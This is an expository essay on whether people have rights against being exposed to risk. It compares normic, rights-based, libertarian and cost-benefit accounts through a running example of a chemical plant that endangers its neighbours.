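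Smith keeps a right against high risks but measures risk differently. On his account, the less abnormal an outcome would be, the higher its risk, and an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation. If making toast starts a fire that kills a neighbour, people will ask about the wiring and why nobody put the fire out. If she dies in a game of Russian roulette, there is nothing to explain, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. This is true even if the player chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers of which only one holds a bullet, so that the chance of death is 1 in 600,000. Likewise, no sequence of winning lottery numbers needs more explanation than any other, however improbable it was.

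Smith measures the abnormality of a harm by ranking possible courses of events from the most normal, at rank zero, upwards. The abnormality is the gap in rank between the most normal cases in which someone performs the act and the most normal cases in which the act also causes that harm. Russian roulette has a gap of zero, which makes the risk as high as possible, while making toast has a large gap. Smith proposes that we have a right against acts for which the gap is below some threshold, which he calls the Normic High Risk Thesis. He doesn't want to replace probability altogether, and accepts that the game becomes less risky in one sense as the player adds empty revolvers.

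On this measure, nobody can avoid infringing rights by spreading a danger across many people. If it would be fairly normal for somebody downstream to die, it would be fairly normal for some particular person to die, and that person has a right against the act. When the dose reaching each person varies in the ordinary way and the highest doses are harmful, pouring the chemical into the river infringes a million rights.

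But suppose that a high fence and a law against trespass keep people away from the river. Anyone who died would have had to climb the fence, and that would need explaining. Smith accepts that pouring the chemical into the river might then infringe no rights, and might be better than using the pond, even if the probability that someone will die is unchanged. He acknowledges that some readers will reject this conclusion.

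The chemical plant's 1-in-100,000 risk could come from routine emissions that occasionally reach a harmful dose, or from an explosion that requires three separate safeguards to fail. The neighbours would have a right against the emissions but perhaps none against the explosion, although both are equally likely to kill them. Smith tentatively links normalcy to responsibility, on the grounds that a person is not fully responsible for a harm that happens only because something unusual intervenes. That is plausible for a man who makes toast in a house with faulty wiring he knew nothing about, but less so for a company that chose the safeguards and knew they could fail.

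### How a harmless act can infringe a right

The sleeper in the roulette case is not harmed, so it is hard to say how strong her right is. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) points out that many theories grade rights by how much harm their holders would suffer if others violated them, so a right against torture is stronger than a right against a slap. Bowen argues that risk itself is never harmful, or is harmful only in a small range of cases, so whatever is wrong with the game must usually be something other than the harm of being put at risk. McCarthy can answer by grading rights by expected harm, since he thinks an act's permissibility depends on what we should expect it to do.

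The legal philosopher Stephen Perry questioned what an expected harm is. If every event has a prior cause that settles it, then the bullet's position was already fixed when the player pulled the trigger, the sleeper was never going to die, and the one-in-six chance reflects only what people didn't know. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, replies with the example of a man who finds a pistol on a table, doesn't know whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be empty, so his companion was never in danger, but the man should not have done it, because he had good reason to think it might be loaded. Handfield and Pisciotta, who defend McCarthy, add in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that the relevant probability is the one a reasonable person would have estimated, since otherwise someone could escape blame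 by miscalculating badly.

John Oberdiek tries to base the right on autonomy instead. As Steigleder describes his argument, a risk resembles a set of traps hidden around someone. Even if she never learns of them and never steps in one, she has fewer safe directions in which to walk. Similarly, if all the red cars of a certain model explode and the blue ones do not, a buyer who knows nothing about this still has fewer acceptable cars to choose from. Bowen lists Oberdiek among those who think that risk is a kind of harm, while Steigleder takes him to deny it.

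Steigleder has two objections to Oberdiek's view. The first concerns a toxin that makes only some people ill, because of a characteristic that nobody can yet detect. Someone without the characteristic could breathe the toxin safely, so she has not lost any safe options, yet exposing her still seems to infringe her rights. Oberdiek cannot easily reply that she might have been susceptible, since that would base the right on the danger of harm, and he wants a basis independent of that danger. This objection suggests that the danger itself matters more than the lost options. The second objection is that well-marked holes dug for roadworks also limit where people can walk, and nobody thinks they infringe pedestrians' rights. It is less damaging, because Oberdiek could say that only serious restrictions count.

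### Risks that people may generally impose

Steigleder bases the right directly on the right not to be harmed. If people have a duty not to damage someone's health, they cannot be free to endanger it whenever they like. But banning every action that endangers someone would restrict people's own rights too severely. He therefore proposes that each person has a right that others not endanger her in any way that matters unless they have good enough reasons, and also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others.

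He then sorts risks by what would go wrong if the law treated them all alike. Some are "risks to freedom", or F-risks, because banning them would restrict people too much. Many of these rarely lead to harm if people take precautions, and any harm is minor or easy to compensate. Someone may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if she can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition that the author signed for the owner's grandfather. Other F-risks could kill or seriously injure individuals but are under the control of the person who creates them. Steigleder includes careful driving here because he thinks an attentive driver can avoid hitting any pedestrian who follows the rules. That seems too optimistic, given Papayannis's point that even the most careful driver will sometimes be distracted.

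All other risks are "risks to well-being", or W-risks. They include any risk of catastrophe, even one that appears controllable. Imposing a W-risk is wrong unless there is a sufficient reason, and Steigleder gives three. The people exposed may freely agree to the risk, knowing the danger. Someone else's more important right may take priority. Or the risk may be part of a social practice that protects everyone's rights better than they would be protected without it, in which case society must insure the people who are unlucky. The chemical plant imposes W-risks because the company can't eliminate the danger and can't compensate a neighbour who dies. The company's profits would not be a sufficient reason to run the plant.

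This account gives more guidance than the Trade-off Idea without treating every drive as an infringement. But McCarthy's complaint about absolute rights applies here too, because we learn little from a right against exposure "without sufficient reasons" until we know which reasons are sufficient. Steigleder replies that a wider theory of rights has to specify them, and his categories partly do so. But he concedes that it is often unclear which harms are minor enough, and that different societies may reasonably give different answers.

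### Compensation for the risk itself

If imposing a risk infringes a right, and people who infringe rights owe compensation, then the company must compensate every neighbour every year. McCarthy reports that Thomson saw this as a good reason to reject the Risk Thesis, since hardly anyone thinks drivers owe money to every pedestrian they pass.

McCarthy answers that there are two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Suppose someone exposes a woman to a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100. Under what McCarthy calls the Direct Payment Rule, that person pays her $10 now. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, that person pays her $100 if she suffers the loss and nothing otherwise. Either way, her prospects are as good as before, provided that payment is certain and that $10 is worth as much to her as a 1-in-10 chance of $100. Under the second rule, the guarantee of payment is itself the compensation, so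 she has already received what she is owed even if she never suffers the loss and is paid nothing.

The Natural Lottery Rule is usually much easier to follow than direct payment. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, direct payment would require about 10,000 times as many transactions. It would also require everyone to know who had endangered whom, and by how much. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, people need to know only who has suffered harm and who caused it, so the rule works even if nobody knows the probability. McCarthy concludes that this rule should govern most risks, which brings his theory close to what people already do.

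He explains punishment in a similar way. If two gunmen differ only in luck, they face the same expected punishment when they fire, even if the law punishes successful attempts severely and failed attempts mildly. This is his response to the concern that it seems unfair to punish the one who hits more severely than the one who misses.

McCarthy denies that people also have a separate right not to be harmed. If they did, someone who endangered and then injured them would infringe two rights and owe compensation twice. He therefore rejects Thomson's Harm Thesis, except where it matches his own view, and treats a harm that is certain to occur as a risk with a probability of one. On this view, Waldron's two careless drivers, Fate and Fortune, infringe exactly the same right, and Fate pays more only because he lost the lottery.

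The Natural Lottery Rule has an obvious weakness when the harm is death. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss McCarthy's example of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. If she develops the disease, no payment is likely to make up for it. But she might have accepted the small risk beforehand for a moderate sum, so paying her that sum now would do more for her than a promise to pay later. Similarly, $100 a year is more useful to a neighbour of the chemical plant than a guarantee to pay after her death.

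### How well the theory fits negligence law

Handfield and Pisciotta compare McCarthy's theory with what they call the Simple Picture of negligence, under which people owe compensation when they wrongly endanger someone and thereby cause her harm. Courts almost always require both. Requiring causation can produce odd results when several people were careless. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men carelessly shot in the plaintiff's direction and only one hit him. Each man's carelessness made it harder to prove that the other had caused the injury.

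A second problem arises when the same disease also has natural causes. Suppose 10 percent of people would get a certain cancer anyway, and a company's carelessness raises the figure to 15 percent. Among 1,000 people exposed, about 150 will get the cancer, about 50 of them because of the company. No patient can show that the company probably caused her illness, since the chance is only one in three. If courts require that proof, all 150 lose. Handfield and Pisciotta explain that McCarthy's theory also allows a Risk Proportionality Rule, under which each patient would receive a third of her full damages. The company would then pay the equivalent of 50 full awards, which matches the harm it did.

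They add their own Hybrid Rule, which charges people for the risks they impose but pays only those who suffer harm. Suppose ten drivers each give every other driver a 5 percent chance of an injury that would take $200 to compensate. Each driver is liable for nine contributions of $10, and any driver who is injured receives $200 from the others.

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that a theory of this kind cannot explain why negligence law measures damages by the victim's actual loss, or why it makes people liable for carelessness. Handfield and Pisciotta think the Natural Lottery Rule explains the measure of damages, because it requires whoever imposed the risk to pay for the actual loss. To explain liability for carelessness, they suggest defining "imposing a risk" so that only careless people do it. They admit that this is something of a legal fiction, since all behaviour carries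 some risk.

That definition also gives up much of the Risk Thesis, because it means that a careful driver imposes no risk and infringes nobody's right. Without the definition, however, the Natural Lottery Rule would apparently make the Sunday driver pay for injuring Jones even if he had driven perfectly, which is strict liability. It is hard to see how the theory could both match negligence law and cover every risk.

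Handfield and Pisciotta acknowledge that McCarthy's theory fits existing law poorly in other places. Courts sometimes find a person careless because he departed from customary practice, without asking how much risk he created. Some also apply a rule of contributory negligence, under which even slight carelessness by the victim bars her claim. A theory based on the size of risks can't easily explain either practice. Handfield and Pisciotta accept that a theory based on causing harm probably describes existing law better, and they recommend McCarthy's mainly as a moral standard for reforming it. Under that standard, courts might have to reconsider whether people who drive heavy SUVs without good reason are taking proper care, even though many people do it.

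### How much good is enough?

On McCarthy's view, the remedies follow from the right against risk. If the chemical plant does enough good, it may run, but the company owes its neighbours compensation for the risk. If it does not, and the neighbours have not agreed to the risk, running the plant is impermissible, and they or the state may stop it. The neighbours' remedy therefore depends on how much good counts as enough.

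Suppose the only good in question is the plant's $1 million annual profit, a death counts as a $10 million loss, and the burdens on the thousand neighbours add up. Suppose also that the good must be at least *k* times the total burden. The permitted risk for each neighbour is then

1,000,000 ÷ (*k* × 1,000 × 10,000,000) = 1 ÷ (10,000 × *k*).

If *k* is 1, the permitted risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the test is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which Fried says is what theories of this kind reduce to. If *k* is 10, the permitted risk is 1 in 100,000, so the plant is just within the limit and may run. If *k* is 20, the limit is 1 in 200,000 and the plant must stay closed.

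McCarthy does not give a value for *k*. He says that the good must be greater than the burden, "probably much greater", that perhaps at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses, and that preventing harm might count for more than other benefits. He openly leaves a lot to intuition, including how much good would justify a particular infringement. This may not matter for his main purpose, which is to show that a theory of rights can make sense of risk at all. A sliding scale does that better than an absolute ban. The High-Risk Thesis also relies on intuition to draw its line.

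But he also wanted a theory of rights to help with cases we are unsure about, and the chemical plant is one of them. Under the Trade-off Idea, a larger risk needs a larger benefit, and playing roulette with an ordinary revolver for fun is ruled out. The idea does not set a threshold for the plant, so a court or legislature would have to choose *k* and decide whether the burdens add up. A neighbour can still insist that she had her right before they chose, but the right alone does not determine whether she may close the plant or only demand compensation.

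## The libertarian view: when payment can replace consent

McCarthy's theory leaves a court or legislature to weigh the benefits of a risky activity against the burden on the people it endangers. Libertarians would like to avoid that weighing. They hold that people have rights over their bodies and property that other people's gains cannot override. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considers whether others may sometimes cross the boundary set by a person's rights without her consent if they pay her afterwards.

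Nozick took up the problem because he wanted to show, against anarchists, that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He supposed that people without a government would hire private agencies to protect them, and that one agency would come to dominate. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that this agency would have to stop outsiders from enforcing justice for themselves, which looks like a violation of their rights. Nozick defended this by arguing that private enforcement is dangerous, since an outsider who decides guilt by reading tea leaves may punish the innocent. He therefore had to work out when people may forbid an act merely because it is risky.

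### How small a chance crosses the line?

In the natural-rights tradition, which goes back to John Locke, taking even a penny from someone without her consent violates her rights. Nozick wonders how small a chance of such a violation would itself be a violation. Perhaps an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm to her reaches some fixed value, so that the permitted probability falls as the harm gets worse. The obvious value to choose is the smallest harm that would violate her rights if it were certain to happen. But if that is the loss of a penny, and a death counts as a $10 million loss, the cut-off for a risk of death is

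$0.01 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1 in a billion.

The chemical plant exposes each neighbour to ten thousand times that risk every year. A driver who gives a pedestrian a 1-in-10-million chance of death imposes a hundred times that risk. A penny isn't the smallest thing a person can own, so the true cut-off would be lower still.

Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled place to draw the line. In a footnote he suggests that it may be a mistake to start from probabilities. A theory built on other considerations might permit one act and forbid another with lower expected harm, without seeming arbitrary. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind, but Smith's account of abnormal outcomes, published fifty years later, is an attempt at one.

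Without a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, people can treat a risky act in three ways. They can forbid and punish it even if it harms nobody, allow it if the person who does it compensates anyone he actually harms, or allow it only if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not they are harmed.

Nozick points out that people can turn payment for risk into compensation for harm, and the reverse. If the plant pays each of its thousand neighbours $100 a year for the exposure, they can pool the $100,000 and use it to compensate victims. Over a century the pool would collect $10 million, enough for the one death expected in that time. If the plant instead owes $10 million to the estate of anyone it kills, a neighbour can sell the right to that money to an investor while she is alive, for up to $100 a year. This partly answers the complaint that compensation after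 death is useless to the person who dies, although Nozick accepts that it would not fully compensate her.

Nozick considers payment for every exposure the fairest arrangement for the risks people impose on each other, but enormously expensive to run. The legal scholar Charles Fried (not the Fried who separates permission from payment) had proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which people would agree to let each other impose the normal risks of life because each would gain the same freedom in return. Nozick objects that a child who dies from one of these risks never gets to use that freedom.

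### Why payment afterwards is not always enough

If the law allowed every crossing that somebody paid for, people would pay only if they were caught. Suppose a man can save $1,000 by secretly dumping waste, with a one-in-four chance of being caught. If caught, he loses the saving and bears a further $2,500 in costs from compensation, the trial and personal distress. His expected gain is ¾ × $1,000 = $750 and his expected cost is ¼ × $2,500 = $625, so he can expect to gain by dumping. The law therefore needs penalties for people who try to avoid paying.

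Nozick has two objections that apply even if everyone pays. One is that paying only full compensation divides the gains unfairly. He defines full compensation as the amount that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened, assuming she takes reasonable steps to limit her loss. Suppose the chemical company would pay each neighbour up to $500 a year for permission to expose her, and she would accept $100. Any price in between would benefit both of them. If the company may expose her without asking and pay only full compensation, she gets $100 and it keeps the $400 gain. Nozick doubts that a court could fix this by awarding the price the two would have agreed on, because the best way to discover that price is to let them bargain.

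Nozick's other objection is that some acts frighten people even when they know they will receive full compensation. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and won $2,000 may think it a good deal. He will feel differently if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises him $2,000 if it happens. He would not spend the month in dread if the stranger might only borrow his car and pay for the inconvenience. If the law allowed assaults as long as the attacker paid compensation, everyone would live in fear of them, including people who were never attacked and so never compensated. Nozick concludes that assault concerns the public as well as its victim, and that the law may forbid it.

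He admits that he can't fully explain this fear. If a broken arm and the money together are worth having, it is unclear why anyone would fear getting them. People raised among random assaults might also learn to live with them, in which case the argument would rest on something fairly shallow.

The argument also works badly for small risks. A 1-in-100,000 chance of death may not frighten the plant's neighbours, but a hundred such plants might. Banning all hundred would be excessive, because a few could run without alarming anyone, but somebody would have to choose which few. A society might choose activities by their value, allowing mining and railways but not roulette. In a world without government, however, nobody is entitled to make that decision.

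### Why prior consent is not always necessary

Nozick also rejects the opposite policy of punishing every crossing without prior consent. People would risk punishment for accidents, and sometimes, as with driving, nobody can obtain consent in time. In other cases asking is possible but extremely expensive, as when the person concerned has taken a vow of silence in a monastery. Nozick sees no reason to distinguish sharply between cases where getting consent is impossible and cases where it is very expensive. He asks which kind of case it would be if identifying the victim used up the whole national income of the United States.

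The efficient policy would allow any act that causes no fear whenever negotiating beforehand costs more than compensating afterwards. Nozick rejects this policy because he thinks a small saving does not justify using someone without her agreement. Requiring the benefits to be "great enough" helps little without a way to decide when they are, and he concedes that he has no precise principle here.

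Nozick differs from Calabresi and Melamed over people who refuse. They favoured a liability rule partly because some owners hold out for a bigger share of the gains. Nozick lets payment replace consent only when something other than refusal prevents agreement. The chemical company knows where its thousand neighbours live, so it can ask them. If one of them simply says no, the company has little excuse for going ahead under Nozick's general argument.

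Nozick is more lenient about pollution. Banning it entirely would rule out too many activities, so he would permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, and would require those who benefit to compensate those who are harmed. Airlines might pay to soundproof houses near an airport, and then pay for any remaining loss in the houses' value. When a polluter costs every American twenty cents, nobody will sue alone, so Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public and keep the money nobody claims.

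### The epileptic driver

A rule that requires payment after harm fails when the person who causes the harm can't pay. One response is to forbid risky acts to anyone without savings or insurance, but that would punish some people who never hurt anybody. Nozick gives the example of a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might never have an accident, but nobody can know that in advance. A ban would make other people safer, but in a society that depends on cars, he would need taxis or a chauffeur.

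Nozick answers that the others may forbid him to drive, provided they compensate him for the disadvantage. He calls this the principle of compensation. It does not require payment for every ban. A woman who stops a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him nothing, and people who live near a factory owe its owner nothing for preventing the use of an efficient but very dangerous process.

At first Nozick explains the difference by saying that nearly everyone drives, whereas few people play roulette on others or run such factories. But playing roulette can also be described as having fun, and running the dangerous process as earning a living, both of which nearly everyone does. He therefore compares a person's situation under the ban with the normal situation. The factory owner loses his most profitable option but still has other profitable ones, so he is not disadvantaged. If the process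 were the only way he could earn a living, he might be owed compensation.

Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid an act only on condition that they pay the person they forbid. This is a third option besides having a right to forbid it without paying and having no right to forbid it at all. He also argues that they need not buy the driver's agreement at whatever price he can get. Someone who pays another person merely not to endanger her is no better off than if he had never existed. He is therefore not entitled to a share of her benefit from the deal, just as a blackmailer isn't entitled to whatever his silence is worth to his victim.

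Under Nozick's principle, the people a ban protects pay the person it restricts, as they do under the fourth of Calabresi and Melamed's rules, but the amounts can be very different. Suppose the chemical plant earns $1 million a year with a dangerous process and would earn $700,000 with a safe one. Under the fourth rule, the neighbours could make the company switch by paying it $300,000 a year. Under Nozick's principle, they would owe nothing, because a company that still makes $700,000 is hardly disadvantaged.

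Nozick thinks his principle discourages excessive bans, because people won't impose a ban if the extra safety is worth less to them than the disadvantage they would have to compensate. That is true of the driver, but not of the plant. Neighbours who valued the extra safety at only $50,000 a year wouldn't impose a ban under the fourth rule, but under Nozick's principle the ban would cost them nothing. His only other safeguard is that a risk must be serious enough to justify prohibition, and he doesn't say how serious.

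Nozick admits that he is not entirely comfortable using a principle he has not worked out. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution for risky acts "radically mistaken" and attributes the mistake to the limits of reasoning from a world without government. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the larger case for a minimal state fails at every step. The principle of compensation could still be right even if that case fails, since it seems fair to help the driver with his taxi fares whether or not a state could arise justly.

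### Waiting for an invasion

The economist Murray Rothbard avoided most of these difficulties by denying that risk alone justifies force. He argues in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) that the law should forbid only physical invasion of someone's person or property. On his view, a person may use force in self-defence only once someone begins an overt act against him, such as pointing a gun at him. Frowning at him from across the street is not enough. Rothbard quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who says the act must be more than "risky" and must involve a specific intent to commit a crime.

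On this view the plant's neighbours cannot stop it from opening, however likely an explosion is. Rothbard replies that life is always risky, and that the law can only move risk from one person to another. If people have to wait for an overt act before defending themselves, they are less safe from attackers but safer from nervous people who shoot too soon. He adds that risk is subjective, so nobody can measure it or add it up across society. Neither argument is convincing. A second containment wall lowers every neighbour's chance of death, and the company bears the cost in money rather than in risk. Rothbard also recommends that people pool their risks through insurance, which would be hard to sell if nobody could measure those risks.

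The neighbours would find it hard to win even after a death. Rothbard wants every plaintiff to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, because any judgment against a defendant involves force, and he thinks it far better to let an aggressor escape than to coerce an innocent person. The plaintiff must also prove a direct causal chain, and statistics are not enough. Suppose emissions from the plant tripled the local rate of a cancer, so that the plant caused two out of every three cases. An ordinary civil court might find for each patient on the balance of probabilities, but Rothbard's court would find for none of them, because the statistics don't show which patients the plant made ill.

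If a neighbour did prove an invasion, Rothbard would award damages, as the court did in *Boomer*, but he would also stop the pollution, so the company could not buy the right to continue by paying damages. Rothbard makes an exception for a polluter who was there first. In his view, an airport that has long sent a certain level of noise over empty land owns the right to keep making that much noise after houses are built there. By the same reasoning, the feedlot in *Spur* would have owned the right to its usual smell, and Del Webb would have had to buy it out.

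Rothbard therefore sets a very low limit on proven pollution, but few victims could meet his conditions for enforcing it. A critic complains on Econlib that these conditions "completely vitiated" his earlier hard line against pollution. In a version of the post on the blog Bet On It, the same critic raises the case of a million people polluting at once, where no victim could trace her illness to any one of them.

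### A limit in numbers

Sauer's *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), published in the same issue of the *Cato Journal* as Rothbard's article, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Sauer says that libertarian principles about force are inconclusive when harm is only possible. He imagines trucks carrying drums marked "toxic" onto a farm above a region's drinking water. The farm's new owner has brought in guard dogs and will not explain. The drums may be empty or safely stored, so it is unclear whether there is a present danger, yet the people who drink the water seem entitled to an explanation.

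Sauer bases his answer on respect for persons, which he thinks underlies property rights. People want to be safe from injury but also free to go about their lives, so respecting them means prohibiting serious risks and allowing trivial ones. He judges that a lifetime chance of serious injury between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is too high and that 1 in 100,000 is too small to complain about, with a grey area around 1 in 10,000. An annual risk of one in a million falls in that grey area, since it adds up to about 1 in 13,000 over 75 years.

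He turns this into yearly limits. A court may stop an activity that gives someone about a 1 in 100,000 or greater chance of serious harm, and should offer no remedy when the chance is 1 in 10 million or less. When it is around 1 in a million, the parties should compromise. For example, a company that keeps explosives in a shed near an office might have to buy a concrete box for them, with the office owner paying part of the cost. If no cheap precaution exists, the company might pay a small sum for the exposure and remain liable for any injury.

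By this standard the neighbours could close the chemical plant, because its risk is at the upper limit. Sauer also makes their case easier to bring than Rothbard does, who would leave the entire burden of proof on them. Under Sauer's proposal, they would first have to show an expert judge that they had reasonable grounds for concern, and would pay for that hearing if they failed. If they succeeded, the company would have to show that the plant was safe enough and pay the neighbours' reasonable costs.

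The economist James Johnston, commenting in the same issue, objected that Sauer had left out the size of the damage. McCarthy's objection to any cut-off also applies to Sauer's limits, since an activity that gave each of 300 million people a 1-in-10-million chance of death each year would cause an expected 30 deaths a year and leave nobody with a remedy. The limits are definite, but they depend on Sauer's judgement about which risks are trivial, and that judgement doesn't follow from the idea of a property boundary.

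### Too strict and too lax

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that natural property rights cannot strike the right balance on pollution. They are so strict that they would restrict much of the freedom their defenders value. But they may also be too lax about unwanted risks that never lead to damage, which should trouble anyone who thinks these rights express respect for persons. Railton concludes that attempts to modify the theory mostly raise more problems than they solve and make it much less appealing.

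If an owner has an absolute right to control her land, every particle of soot that lands there without her consent violates that right. *Libertarianism and Pollution* makes the same point about a laser beam, whose intensity should not matter if the right is absolute. Rothbard had excused radio waves, arguing that they are invisible and harmless. The essay argues that this reasoning does not excuse most noise, light and air pollution, much of which people can detect.

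Pure risk causes the opposite problem. In a year when the plant neither leaks nor explodes, the neighbours have no complaint under a strict theory of invasion, because nothing has crossed their boundaries. Libertarians could extend the boundary to cover exposure to risk, but then almost everyone would need permission to drive or light a fire. If they make exceptions for small risks or valuable activities, they have to judge which risks are small enough and which activities are valuable enough. McCarthy counts both Nozick and Railton among those who doubt that a theory of rights can handle risk. His own solution, the Trade-off Idea, is to do the weighing that libertarians hoped to avoid.

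A libertarian can reply that the exceptions come from the rights themselves. If everyone has the same right to use her property and to be safe on it, no one's right can be unlimited. Keating, in *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong*, reads nuisance law this way, as an attempt to reconcile conflicting equal rights by protecting the reasonable use and enjoyment of land. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, pairs a right against negligent, reckless or intentional risks with a liberty to act in other ways. On such a view, neighbours may light ordinary fires near each other because each has the same freedom, and nobody has to work out whether the fires benefit society as a whole.

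This reply deals well with risks that people impose on each other about equally. Like Geistfeld's account, it treats the chemical plant differently because only one side creates the danger. It explains less well how much danger the company may create. "Reasonable" and "negligent" need a standard, and if that standard compares the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent, the theory limits risk in the same way as its rivals. Nozick had already accepted a similar test for pollution, provided that the people who benefit actually pay the costs.

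## The view that costs and benefits set the limit

On pollution, Nozick settled for comparing benefits with costs, as most modern governments do for dangerous activities in general. Critics object that this adds up gains and losses across different people, as if lower prices for the chemical plant's customers could make up for its killing a neighbour.

Fried objects that the philosophers and lawyers who reject adding up costs and benefits on principle have not produced another rule for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. She has reservations about cost-benefit analysis as governments practise it, and she allows that ordinary politics with some procedural safeguards might do better.

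Fried uses "aggregation" for any method that adds expected gains and losses across people, including methods that count some people's losses more heavily. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* examines one such method, prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. A prioritarian regulator might require a second containment wall beside a poor town but not beside a rich one. *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* also points out that people who judge rules by their consequences need not want to maximise wealth. But extra weights would not satisfy Fried's critics, because enough small gains to other people could still outweigh one person's death.

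### Why harm cannot be the test

Many writers on tort hold that conduct is wrongful if it harms someone and the person who acted was at fault. Fried argues that the harm requirement does not help decide which risks to allow. When the company applies to open its plant, it has not yet hurt anybody. If "harm" covers only completed injuries, nothing is harmful when the decision is made, but counting a chance of harm would make almost everything people do harmful.

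The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend the injury requirement as a protection for liberty. Most people drive carelessly now and then, and because they usually hit nobody, nobody can sue them. Fried replies that a rule that requires an injury permits all dangerous conduct, not just a little of it. Under such a rule, an inspector could not condemn a badly built scaffold until it had fallen on someone. American law treats speech roughly this way because Americans value free speech unusually highly. Courts seldom ban a publication in advance, so a person it libels has to sue afterwards. Fried doubts that Goldberg and Zipursky want the same rule for scaffolding.

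Her main example is an imaginary vaccine against AIDS. A drug regulator weighs the costs and benefits and approves it, and in its first year it saves an estimated several thousand lives and kills one person. The victim's family sues, and the court finds that the company broke a "duty not to injure". If the court means only that the company must compensate the family, it does not contradict the regulator, because it has decided who pays for the harm, not whether to allow the risk. But if the court means that the company should not have sold the vaccine, the company needs to know whether to keep selling it next year, when the vaccine will probably kill someone else.

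According to Fried, rights theorists of tort have mostly answered whether someone should pay for an injury, while believing they had answered whether the risky conduct should be permitted. She blames their habit of studying tort law apart from the rest of regulation. By the time a case reaches court, the injury has already happened, and the judge only has to decide whether one party should pay the other. The thousands of people whom a ban on the vaccine would have left unprotected are not parties to the case.

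Papayannis could accept most of this, since he does not claim that the right not to be harmed normally justifies an injunction. But then the right does not help a regulator decide which cement works may open.

Some writers think risky conduct is wrong for a different reason. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that a failed attempt at murder is wrong because of what it conveys about the intended victim's worth. Fried thinks this covers too few cases, since a man driving 45 miles an hour down a crowded street with a limit of 30 need not feel contempt for anyone. She argues that even aiming a gun at someone's head is wrong mainly because that person could have been killed.

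### What fault turns out to mean

A fault standard is more promising because it can distinguish a carefully run plant from a carelessly run one. That requires specifying how much care the company owes, and Fried finds that rights theorists either don't specify it or rely on something close to a comparison of costs and benefits.

Jules Coleman, a leading theorist of corrective justice (the principle that people must repair the losses they wrongfully cause), long chose not to specify what duties people owe one another. He thought corrective justice explains what follows when someone breaks a duty, and another part of moral philosophy has to say what the duties are. Rahul Kumar says that a pedestrian may expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits, which leaves open what is acceptable. David Owen does set a limit, but he does so by weighing good against harm, and counts an act as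 justified if it is likely to do more good than the harm it foreseeably risks.

Charles Fried, whose pooling of normal risks Nozick rejected, held that it is wrong to expose people to "undue" risk. Whether a risk is undue depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on how much good the act would do. He added that once someone has weighed these, it is absolutely wrong to go against the result. Barbara Fried remarks that people who care only about welfare could happily accept such a right, since they get to decide what is in it. The same comment applies to McCarthy's Trade-off Idea.

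These quotations show that the theories Fried surveys could amount to cost-benefit analysis, but not that they must, as she acknowledges. Most of the theories are too vague to tell, so she asks their defenders to explain how they differ from cost-benefit analysis.

One possible difference is that a rule can weigh costs against benefits without adding them up across people. It could compare the danger to one neighbour with the benefit to one customer, and ignore how many customers there are. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, is often read this way. Fried thinks that contractualists can justify some departures from standard cost-benefit analysis, such as more concern for the worst off, but that every plausible version of contractualism will end up aggregating somehow. In this article she asserts this last claim more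 than she argues for it.

She also leaves aside most of the other distinctions that moral philosophers draw, such as whether a harm is intended and whether anyone can identify the victim beforehand. She suspects these distinctions matter little to a regulator, because nearly all useful but dangerous activities fall on the same side of them. The builders of a bridge, for example, do not want any workers to die, and they may be able to predict roughly how many will but not which ones.

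### The negligence formula

The best-known statement of the test is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that had broken loose from its moorings. A person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. If *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the reduction in the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the loss, she should take it when

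*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the chemical company could add three precautions in turn, each halving the remaining risk. Without them, as before, each of a thousand neighbours faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, and each death counts as a $10 million loss.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented each year | Each neighbour's yearly risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second containment wall | $30,000 | $50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
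| Automatic shut-off valves | $40,000 | $25,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Underground tanks | $100,000 | $12,500 | 1 in 800,000 |

The company should build only the wall. It has to consider each precaution separately because the wall and the valves together cost $70,000 and prevent $75,000 of expected loss, so the pair looks worthwhile even though the valves cost more than they save.

The formula determines how safe the plant must be, but whether it should run at all depends on a second comparison. With the wall in place, the neighbours still bear an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If the plant's $1 million profit is the only benefit, the plant is still well worth running, and the permitted risk is 1 in 200,000.

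The answer changes if only ten people live nearby, because the wall would then prevent just $500 of expected loss a year. The company would not have to build it, and each of the ten would face twice the danger that each of the thousand did. A defender of the formula will say that $30,000 a year could save more lives elsewhere. Critics of aggregation object that how much protection a person gets then depends on how many other people happen to need it.

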